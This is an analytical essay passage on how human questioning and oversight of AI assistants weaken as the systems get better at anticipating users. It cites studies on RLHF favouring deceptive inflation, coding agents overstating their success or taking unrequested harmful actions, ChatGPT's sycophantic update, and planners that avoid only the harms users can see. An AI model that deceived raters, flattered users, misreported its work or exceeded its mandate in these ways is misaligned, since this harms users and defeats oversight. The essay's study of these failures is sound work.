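A shopper who saw only the advice would have had no reason to question one version more than the other. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on immediate ratings told a shopper that two products had the 8K resolution they required when neither did. These shoppers found out because the researchers told them, but nobody tells the traveller about her extra ticket.

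### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the traveller asks for an explanation when she expects the answer to be worth more than the trouble of getting it. Let *p* be the probability she gives to something being wrong, *L* what she would lose if it were, and *r* the chance that asking would put it right. Let *v* be whatever else the answer is worth to her, such as helping her justify a fare to her employer, and *c* the cost of asking. Then she asks when

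*p* × *r* × *L* + *v* > *c*

Surprise raises *p*, and higher stakes raise *L*. For simplicity, suppose asking always works (*r* = 1), has no other value (*v* = 0) and takes a dollar's worth of her time. If a mistake would cost her $240, she asks whenever she thinks the chance of one is above 1 in 240.

If a normal-looking booking has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong, asking about it is worth only 48 cents, as before, so she doesn't bother. When she finds herself on a 6:00 flight, she might put the chance at 1 in 3, which makes asking worth $80. But if the possible loss were $2,400, asking about even the normal-looking booking would be worth $4.80, enough to justify the question. Users of a very predictable system may still ask about its most important actions.

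Trust lowers *p* at every level of surprise. If trust cut her estimate for the 6:00 flight from 1 in 3 to 1 in 300, asking would be worth only 80 cents, and she wouldn't ask.

This is a simple model, and Chan's loan experiments suggest that people misjudge what an explanation is worth to them. But even a user who followed the model perfectly could leave a lot of harm unquestioned. *p* is only her belief, and it can stay wrong if she never asks about normal-looking actions. *L* includes only her own loss. A lie to the airline harms the airline, but she loses nothing unless someone finds out.

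### Four ways for questions to fall

Whether the traveller should worry about asking fewer questions depends on what has happened to the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The user questions 60 of the harmful ones because they surprise her, and every question leads to a correction. The other 40 look fine to her and go unquestioned. Then the assistant gets better at anticipating her, with one of these results:

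- **(a)** Every kind of harm becomes rarer at the same rate, leaving 10 harmful actions. She questions six of them.
- **(b)** The assistant stops doing the harmful things that surprised her and carries on with the other 40. She questions none.
- **(c)** Harm falls to 10 as in (a), but she trusts the assistant so much that she questions only two.
- **(d)** Harm becomes rarer as in (a), but the assistant takes ten times as many actions.

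The last column of the table shows how much she would save on average by asking about one more action, picked at random from those she didn't question, if each harm costs her $240. It doesn't account for any questions she asks about harmless actions.

| | Actions | Harmful | Questioned | Unquestioned harms | Value of one more question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 | $10.21 |
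| (a) | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 4 | $0.97 |
| (b) | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 | $9.60 |
| (c) | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 8 | $1.92 |
| (d) | 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 | $0.97 |

In (a), questions and harm both fall by 90%, so the argument's conclusion is false. It is true in (b) and (c), where questions fall faster than harm. But the user in (c) is still much better off than she was at first, with eight unquestioned harms instead of 40. Questions can therefore fall faster than harm without more harm going unquestioned.

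Even in (b), no more harm gets through than before, but the user no longer sees evidence that her assistant makes mistakes. At first, she corrected 60 of every thousand actions, which gave her good reason to be careful about what she delegated. Now she has nothing to correct, so she might reasonably decide to let it handle her mortgage.

The general relationship is

unquestioned harms = actions × harm rate × (1 − share of harms questioned)

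At first, she questions 60% of harms, so the last term, the share she doesn't question, is 0.4. If she stops asking altogether, it rises to 1, a 2.5-fold increase. With the number of actions fixed, unquestioned harm can therefore increase only if total harm falls by less than 60%. If she had been questioning 95% of harms, the last term could rise twentyfold, and total harm would have to fall by 95% to offset that. The argument is most worrying for systems whose users now check them well, because those users have more to lose if they stop asking.

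The number of actions matters too. OpenAI's Dots are agents within ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a request, through the accounts a user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, after limiting them to a $100 plan. OpenAI credits the change to cheaper and more efficient models. As the price of each action falls, users will presumably have agents take more actions, which makes (d) likely. A user who didn't request an action may also have made no prediction about it, and may not know that it happened.

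In (d), asking about one more action is worth less than a dollar, although the unquestioned harms cost the user $9,600 in total. She may well still come out ahead, because she also gets about ten times as many useful actions. But asking more isn't a sensible way to solve the problem. Even to keep questioning 60% of the harms, she has to notice the surprising ones among 10,000 actions instead of 1,000.

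### Planning to avoid surprise

Preference anticipation usually reduces surprise as a side effect, but some roboticists aim for it directly. *Explicable behaviour* is behaviour chosen to match what an observer expects, so that no explanation seems needed. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planner that gives each possible plan π a total cost and picks the plan with the lowest:

total cost of π = *C*(π) + min *f*(*D*(π, π′))

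*C*(π) is the planner's own cost, such as time or energy. *D*(π, π′) is the distance between π and a plan π′ that the observer expects. If she would accept several plans, "min" means that the planner uses the closest one. The function *f* gives larger distances larger penalties.

The planner can't simply copy the plan people expect, because they may expect something the robot can't do. According to *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), the chosen plan must be one the robot can carry out, though it may no longer be the robot's best.

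One simple measure of distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans, *A* and *B*:

*D* = 1 − (number of actions in both) / (number of actions in either)

One measure of the distance between two plans is zero if they contain the same actions and one if they have none in common. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) combines three such measures. People marked each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, and the researchers fitted a function that predicted the resulting scores from the distances.

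Suppose the traveller expects her assistant to ask the airline for a free move, take the 11:00 seat and update her calendar. The planner gives this plan a score of 5, where lower is better, because asking the airline means a long wait in a chat queue. Buying a new ticket instead is quicker and scores only 2, because nobody told the planner to count the money she spends. The two plans contain four different actions and share two of them (taking the seat and updating the calendar), so the distance between them is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Let the penalty be ten times the distance.

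| | Ask for a free move | Buy a new ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's own cost | 5 | 2 |
| Total, if distance covers every action | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Total, if distance covers only what she can see | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

When the distance covers every action, the planner requests the free move because the traveller didn't expect a purchase. Explicable planning then saves her $240, even though its designer forgot to count her money. When the distance covers only the seat and the calendar entry, the two plans look identical, so the penalty is zero however heavily the designer weights it, and the planner buys the ticket. It would still avoid a 6:00 departure, which she would see. An assistant built like this removes only the oddities its user can see, as in (b).

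A designer can also leave the behaviour alone and change what people expect. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a restaurant robot that can't pass between two tables. Customers expect it to take the direct route, so its detour looks strange, but two barriers would make the detour look natural. In their calculation, the barriers weren't worth adding if the robot served each customer once, but they were if it served the same customers up to ten times. These barriers also show customers accurately where the robot can go, but a designer could use the same method to make a bad route look natural.

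The robot could also follow its own best plan and explain it to the user. This takes some of her time, but it corrects her mental model. If the robot conforms to her expectations instead, any mistakes in them remain.

### Who has learned whom?

Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish the system's model of the user from the user's model of the system. Improving either can reduce surprise, so counting the user's questions won't show which has improved.

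Suppose the traveller has learned that her assistant relies on old emails and prefers certain airlines. Its bookings rarely surprise her, but she can guess where it is likely to go wrong, and she would notice if it started behaving differently. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes a planner that allows for this kind of learning by taking into account how a person's expectations change as she watches the robot.

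Suppose instead that the assistant has learned about her. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, says these two agents can use people's emails, logins and calendar events to be more helpful. In their paper on the robot with the birthday cake, Spillner and colleagues propose a robot that remembers past interactions with its owner, so that it can work out which part of an explanation would be new to her. A robot with this memory could probably also work out which actions she would find odd, and avoid them. She would then ask fewer questions without having learned anything about how it works.

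A researcher could test whether the traveller has learned how the assistant works or the assistant has learned her preferences by asking her to predict what it would book for a colleague with different habits. If she has learned how it works, she should do fairly well. Otherwise, she may be able to predict only her own bookings, because they are what she wants.

Surprise can also fade through repetition, even if neither the user nor the system learns anything. In the restaurant calculation, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that each time people see the same odd behaviour, it has γ times the effect it had the time before, where γ is less than one. After *T* occasions, the total effect is (1 − γ^*T*) / (1 − γ) times the first one. With γ = 0.9, ten detours have only about 6.5 times the effect of the first. They didn't measure this decline, but it is plausible. If it is right, a user who doesn't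 question a system's harmful habit the first few times becomes steadily less likely to ask about it.

### Training on what people can see

(b) can come about even if nobody designs a system to avoid surprises. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a system's outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This is now only one of several training methods, but it remains important. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this method favours when the people giving feedback see only part of what the system did.

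Raters can judge only how good the system's behaviour looks, so with enough feedback, training favours whatever looks best to them. For any way of behaving,

how good it looks = how good it is + overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate for a way of behaving is the average amount by which raters think too well of it, and the underestimate is the average amount by which they think too badly of it. If one way of behaving is worse than another but looks better, it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call a larger overestimate *deceptive inflation*. They call a smaller underestimate *overjustification* when the system gives up something of real value to achieve it, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to plan what to do next. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially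 Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result for AI agents: a worse way of behaving must gain at least as much from raters' errors as it loses in real value.

Suppose that raters see only the traveller's final itinerary. If the assistant asks the airline to move her for free, she gets on the 11:00 flight 90% of the time, which is worth 10 points. The other 10% of the time, someone else takes the seat while the assistant waits, which is worth nothing. Buying a ticket always gets her the seat, but is really worth only 4 points because it wastes money.

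| | Ask for a free move | Buy a new ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Real average value | 9 | 4 |
| How good it looks to trusting raters | 9 | 10 |

Training therefore favours buying the ticket, because the raters overestimate that choice by 6 points and it loses only 5 points of real value.

More suspicious raters wouldn't help here. If they suspect that some of the 11:00 bookings involved a needless purchase, they have to mark all of them down equally, because they can't tell which ones did. Buying a ticket still produces more of these bookings, so it still gets the higher average rating. Suspicion does help in one of Lang and colleagues' examples, where an assistant can hide the error messages from a failed software installation. If raters treat a missing message as a bad sign, the assistant has no reason to hide it. But in another example, raters who are too suspicious lead the assistant to produce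 long logs that they don't want to read.

Feedback of this kind reduces only the harms that raters notice, and it makes hidden harms more common whenever they improve the visible result. This can be worse than (b), where the hidden harms stay at 40. If users see roughly what the raters saw, they will also miss the harms that survive training. The problem shrinks if raters can see more than users do, such as a record of every payment.

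A related result concerns training systems to report what they know. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), if an evaluator makes mistakes in training and the pattern behind them is learnable, a sufficiently capable system is guaranteed to generalise in an undesirable way. The danger is that it gives the answer the evaluator would mark as correct when that answer is wrong. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in new situations.

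These theorems show what idealised training rewards, and Lang and colleagues assume unlimited feedback. Experiments are needed to determine how often real assistants end up behaving this way.

### Fewer questions as a sign of success

A designer could reply that people *should* ask fewer questions as a system gets better. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people need fewer explanations as they get to know each other, and that long-time collaborators ideally work together without words. A traveller who still had to correct 60 bookings in every thousand would be right to look for another assistant. Many surprises also don't indicate a mistake. Spillner and colleagues note that a user may be surprised because she is missing a fact, like the owner who doesn't know that the cake is too big for the fridge. A robot that prevents this sort of surprise doesn't weaken oversight.

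This reply is right about (a). Asking about another action would cost the user a dollar and save her 97 cents, so she may as well not ask about the rest. The reply is mostly right about (c), where the user should ask somewhat more than she does but is far better off than when she asked all the time.

It fails for (b), where one more question would save her $9.60, but she can't tell that she is in (b). She sees no surprising actions and hears no bad news, just as she would if her assistant never did anything wrong. Someone would have to look for harm without relying on her questions. A thorough check of 250 randomly chosen actions that she hadn't questioned would find about ten harmful ones in (b) and about one in (a).

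The comparison with old colleagues is also incomplete, because colleagues who work well together in silence have usually learned about each other, partly by arguing when one did something the other didn't expect. An assistant with access to the traveller's email and calendar can learn a great deal about her before it makes its first booking, but by then she has learned almost nothing about it.

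## Do people question systems less as the systems improve?

As an assistant improves, users have more reason to check it less, because they see fewer surprises and have better grounds for trusting what they don't see. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studying simulated cockpits and baggage screening found that people check a machine less when it behaves steadily, and miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Records from *coding agents*, AI systems that write and run software for a user, are more mixed. Users approve nearly everything an agent asks permission to do, but they still interrupt and correct it often.

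### Watching a machine that works

*Automation complacency* is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated plane on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constantly low or constantly high for some participants, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

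After about 20 minutes, people whose routine performed at a constant level were much worse at catching what it missed than people whose routine's performance changed. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so the finding is about steadiness as well as quality. A user might stop paying close attention to an assistant just because its error rate stays the same month after month.

The effect disappeared when participants' only task was to watch for malfunctions. They then caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Complacency therefore seems to depend a lot on how people divide their attention. This fits Hüholt's experiments, in which participants had no other task and most opened the explanation.

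*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that experts become complacent too and that simple practice doesn't fix this. The review links complacency to *automation bias*, in which people using an imperfect decision aid miss problems the aid didn't flag or follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

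If people pay less attention to a machine because it works, its failures should draw their attention back. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, had 60 people play the computer game Snake while a small robot crossed a map beside them. Participants had to press a button whenever the robot made an error, defined as entering a certain type of square, such as water. They couldn't pause the game, so watching the robot was likely to slow their play.

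Each participant watched three trips of about a minute, two of which included an error. In the 20 seconds around an error, participants left longer gaps between key presses than in a comparable 20 seconds without one, which Rosenthal and Carter interpret as closer monitoring. The evidence is thin, because the total number of key presses did not fall significantly (p = 0.08) and part of the delay may be the time participants took to reach over and press the button.

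Half of the participants had been told beforehand that the robot's program avoided those squares. They tended to play better than the others on the first two maps, but not on the third, when everyone was used to the robot. An explanation given in advance may therefore let people look away from the robot sooner, as experience does. The robot made as many errors for these participants as for the others, and they were no slower to report them, so watching less did them no harm in this easy task.

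### Looking for something rare

Even a user who keeps checking may miss a larger share of a system's mistakes as it improves, because people are worse at spotting things when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper on the same problem, reports that the participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

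The difference was even larger in a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean more misses. The table shows how many targets people would miss in 10,000 searches, assuming for simplicity that the game's items appeared exactly 1% and 0.15% of the time.

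| | Targets | Share missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory search, target in 50% of images | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| Laboratory search, target in 1% of images | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Game, item in 1% of bags | 100 | 8% | 8 |
| Game, item in 0.15% of bags | 15 | 73% | 11 |

In the laboratory, people missed four times the share of targets when targets were 50 times rarer, so the number missed fell by more than 90%. In the game, the number missed didn't fall. The game compared different items, and the rare ones may also have been harder to see, so this result is less certain. Still, it means a system could make far fewer mistakes without its users missing any fewer of them.

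Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review the likely reasons people miss more targets when targets are rare. People remain about as good at telling a target from everything else, but they want more evidence before reporting one, and they may stop searching sooner. Someone who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row is also inclined to press it again out of habit. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people's attention drifts more when targets are rare. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets despite their training, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn.

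Telling people after each search whether they were right tends to make the effect stronger. Most searches contain no target, so most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In several tasks that Caruso and colleagues describe, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only when people received feedback.

The traveller gets plenty of this discouraging feedback, and some of it is false. Whenever a trip goes smoothly, she concludes the booking was fine, even if it included a needless $240 ticket. She is also less likely to notice a problem than the people in these experiments, who knew what they were looking for and had agreed to look.

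### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people handle these requests. A research firm had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

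Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The older research would predict this decline, because the testers had seen a long run of harmless prompts and the dangerous one was a rare exception. But the testers may also have been tired. And unless the firm placed the dangerous prompt at random, those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

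The testers also had little at stake, because they knew they were in a study and the code wasn't theirs. Users protecting their own work may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, but has no doubt that people who must click "OK" every few steps will stop being careful.

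On this evidence, the decline matters less than the low starting point, because people who approve prompts refuse few dangerous commands to begin with. If their refusal rate fell from 17% to 5%, the share of dangerous commands that get through would rise from 83% to 95%, an increase of about 14%. The agent would have to propose only about 13% fewer dangerous commands to offset that.

### Fewer interventions, more interruptions

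Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

Interventions fell by 39%, but there was also less to correct, so the drop doesn't show that the staff became less watchful. If the success rate doubled from 28% to 56%, failures would have fallen from 72% to 44%, also a 39% drop. With a higher starting rate, failures would have fallen faster than interventions, meaning people intervened more often per failure, and the reverse is true for a lower one. Anthropic reports only that the success rate doubled, and it measured success on the hardest tasks but interventions across all sessions, so we can't tell from these figures whether people intervened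 more or less often per failure.

The report also compares members of the public with different amounts of experience using Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A *turn* is the work the agent does in response to one message. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action in advance and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

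These figures are good evidence that people don't simply stop checking as they gain confidence, but the increase could have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that new users seldom need to interrupt because they start with settings that make them approve each action. People who disliked the agent had also presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced users differ from the new users in more than experience.

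Users can also interrupt more turns but a smaller share of actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each message from a novice led to about five actions and each message from an expert to about twelve. If new users resemble the novices and experienced users the experts, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions (5% of turns, five actions each) and experienced users about 0.75 times (9% of turns, twelve actions each). This estimate is rough because the study rated how well people knew the subject of the task, not how long they had used the tool. But it suggests that experienced users may scrutinize a typical action less, even though they interrupt more turns.

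Complex work also seems to get less human attention than simple work. Among outside developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the automated classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

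*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the company. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share their work on public software projects, and about 69% of the sessions involved Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After another 46% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something didn't work.

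The interruption rate stayed about the same over the eight months of data, even as users handed over much more of the work. In February, the agent wrote practically all of the code in fewer than 20% of sessions, and in recent months it did so in more than half. The agents' work also seems to have improved. Users kept 44% of the code agents produced in the sessions released in April and 59% in the larger collection released in September, though the larger collection also covers more projects and a different mix of agents.

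These developers evidently kept objecting as they delegated more, but they were early adopters and may be more demanding than most users. The data also leave out some of the worst sessions, because a developer who abandons an agent's work never submits the session log.

### What users approve and what they reject

Users' responses to permission prompts give a very different impression. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026, they accepted 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%.

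Users may have become more careless, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of people and commands behind the permission prompts had also changed, because many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

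Since August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose another default. People on these plans will be asked to approve far fewer actions and so will refuse fewer, whatever they think of the agent. Comparing refusals before and after that date will mostly measure the change in the product.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, 13 times the rate for individual actions. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern. Finishing a plan made up only 0.1% of agents' steps, but it was the last step before 14.7% of interruptions. Some of these interruptions may be users declining the plan.

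A plan is short, comes at a natural break in the work, and concerns things the user has an opinion about. In the study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Similarly, the traveller would probably reject a plan to put her on the 6:00 flight but accept "move to the 11:00 flight". The assistant would choose between changing her ticket for free and buying a new one only when it carried out the plan.

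### How often people ask for reasons

A user can correct an agent without asking it anything, so an intervention is not the same as an explanation request. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason.

| Why users interrupted Claude Code | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
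| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| To change what they were asking for | 5% |

None of these common reasons for interrupting the agent involves wanting to know why it did something, though the list covers only 68% of interruptions and some of the rest may have. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is therefore mostly evidence about people who want to steer the agent rather than get an explanation.

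Counts of pushback can leave out requests for explanation. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, labels such a request as pushback only if it casts doubt on a choice the agent made. Under that rule, a neutral "why?" from the traveller would not count, even if the answer exposed the needless ticket.

Other categories are too broad. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific purpose of a message, at 18.2%, was to understand code or how it behaved. Some of these users were probably asking about what the agent had just done, and others about code that people wrote long before.

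For ordinary chatbots, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to counting explanation requests. It covers 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each with Claude, from one week in January 2026. In 15.8% of them, the user questioned the AI's reasoning, which can include asking it to explain itself. In 8.7%, the user checked an important fact.

Anthropic's 15.8% is a share of conversations, whereas the experiment by Kim and colleagues measured the share of responses that led to a request for an explanation, which was at most 3.5%. The rate per conversation should be higher because users have more chances to ask in a longer conversation. If each response had an independent 3.5% chance of prompting a request, about 16% of five-response conversations would include at least one. The two studies define a question differently, so the close match is partly luck.

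People questioned Claude less when it made something for them, such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

| What users did | When Claude made something | In other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned its reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Noticed missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations and refined the results more often, so they weren't less engaged overall. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished, so users see no need to question it. If so, they could ask fewer questions as a system's work starts to look better, even if it contains as many mistakes as before. But users may also have run the code or shown the document to a colleague, and a chat log wouldn't record either. The study covers only one week of conversations, so it can't show whether people are asking more or fewer questions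 over time.

### The harms that go uncounted

Records of objections can't show how many harmful actions nobody questioned, but a few studies looked for problems independently of what users noticed.

Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan developers' saved code for security flaws. It found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines where the agent had written practically everything, compared with 0.15 where people and agents had shared the writing and 0.12 where people had written all the code. But users pushed back about equally often in all three kinds of session. A program with a security flaw usually seems to work, so this is what one would expect if people object mainly to faults they can see. The evidence isn't conclusive, because scanners raise false alarms and the projects developers hand over entirely to an agent may differ from the others.

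Baumann and colleagues also cite an analysis of their sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions. A user who believes an agent's overstated claim has little reason to ask how the work went.

Anthropic looked for serious harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database. So user approval did not reliably stop serious harm. The rate in ordinary sessions could be far lower, because the flagged sessions had already looked suspicious. An AI model judged how bad each action was and whether the user had asked for it.

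The rare-target experiments best fit (c) of the four ways questions could fall, in which faults become rarer and people catch a smaller share of them. The security flaws look more like (b), in which users correct the faults they can see and leave the rest. The longest turns in Claude Code also show signs of (d). They grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, so users who let it run that long have more work to check at once.

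The steady interruptions in SWE-chat don't fit any of the four, because all of them assume that users question a smaller share of what the system does. Interruptions may hold steady because people give better agents harder work. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the average session's work rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Someone who always gives the agent tasks at the limit of its ability will keep seeing it fail, however good it gets. The traveller has less opportunity to set harder tasks, since she needs much the same kinds of flight every year.

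User records alone aren't enough to distinguish (a), where oversight keeps working, from (b), where it has stopped catching anything. Suppose 3% of an agent's permission prompts were harmful. Users who refused exactly those would approve 97% of prompts, but so would users who refused 3% at random and let nearly all of the harmful commands through. The researchers who ran the experiment with 1,053 testers could tell the difference because they knew which command was dangerous.

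## Which forms of oversight depend on users' questions?

Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance which of an AI system's actions are harmful, so designers and lawmakers often rely on people to object. A company may add a button that shows the system's reasons, or collect ratings and complaints. European law gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them, and some alignment researchers propose that people question advanced AI systems about their plans. If AI systems became better at anticipating what people want, some of these arrangements would weaken far more than others.

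### Explanations on request

In decision support, an AI system advises a professional, who can ask for its reasons and makes the final decision. She will ask only if she has doubts or a use for the answer. If she misses a mistake, there may be nobody else who could notice it. Most participants in Chan's experiment skipped the available explanations, even with real loans at stake.

The person who can ask for an explanation is often not the one harmed by the mistake. When a lender's system wrongly rates a borrower as risky, the loan officer sees the rating, but the borrower loses the loan. In the simple model of when a question is worth asking, the officer's loss *L* may be close to zero, so even a surprising rating may not seem worth asking about.

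Preference anticipation makes this worse if the system learns from the officers. If a bank's officers distrust gaps in employment more than repayment records justify, a system trained to make recommendations they accept would learn to mark down applicants with gaps. The officers would find its ratings more sensible and ask fewer questions, while the bank turned away more good borrowers.

An officer who has to give a rejected applicant a reason will still open the explanation, but she will be looking for something to tell the applicant and may not check whether it is true.

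### Ratings and complaints

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

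User feedback had failed twice, first in training and then in testing. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training signals, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, it also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI, which had no specific test for sycophancy, decided to trust the users' response.

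Users soon complained that the model had become fawning, according to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI says it spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. The complaints probably mattered, but the company doesn't say how much they contributed to its decision.

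People who enjoy flattery have no reason to rate it poorly. But even when everyone who suffers a harm objects, a company that looks at the average rating can miss their objections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update makes an AI system more flattering, and 1,000 people each rate a conversation with it. The flattery leads 30 people to give a thumbs-up instead of a thumbs-down. It also leads 10 people, who would otherwise have been satisfied, into decisions they immediately regret. Even if all 10 give a thumbs-down, the update gains 20 thumbs-up overall.

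A handful of complaints, by contrast, can alert a company. If a fault affects a million users and only one in 10,000 notices it and complains, the company can expect 100 complaints. It was also easy to confirm that this model approved of terrible ideas, since anyone could describe one to it and read the reply.

The traveller's needless $240 ticket is much harder to catch this way. If her assistant made the same mistake for 2,000 customers, they would lose $480,000 in total. At the same complaint rate, the chance that none of them would complain is 0.9999^2,000, or about 82%.

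An AI system that was better at anticipating users' preferences would get higher ratings, and it could also get fewer complaints. If it could tell who liked flattery, it might flatter only them and be blunt with everyone else, so the people most likely to complain would never see the flattery. OpenAI doesn't suggest that the April update did this. It does say, however, that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

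### Legal rights to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the EU's highest court what information the company had to provide.

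According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see.

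The Court wants an account of how the decision was made, so even a persuasive case that the customer was a bad risk would not meet this standard.

The EU's AI Act adds another right. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. When an organisation makes a decision using the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring and lending, the person concerned can obtain an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects, or affect the person about as seriously and, in that person's own view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the person must also consider a decision with legal effects adverse, but the right is clearly meant for people who are unhappy with a decision.

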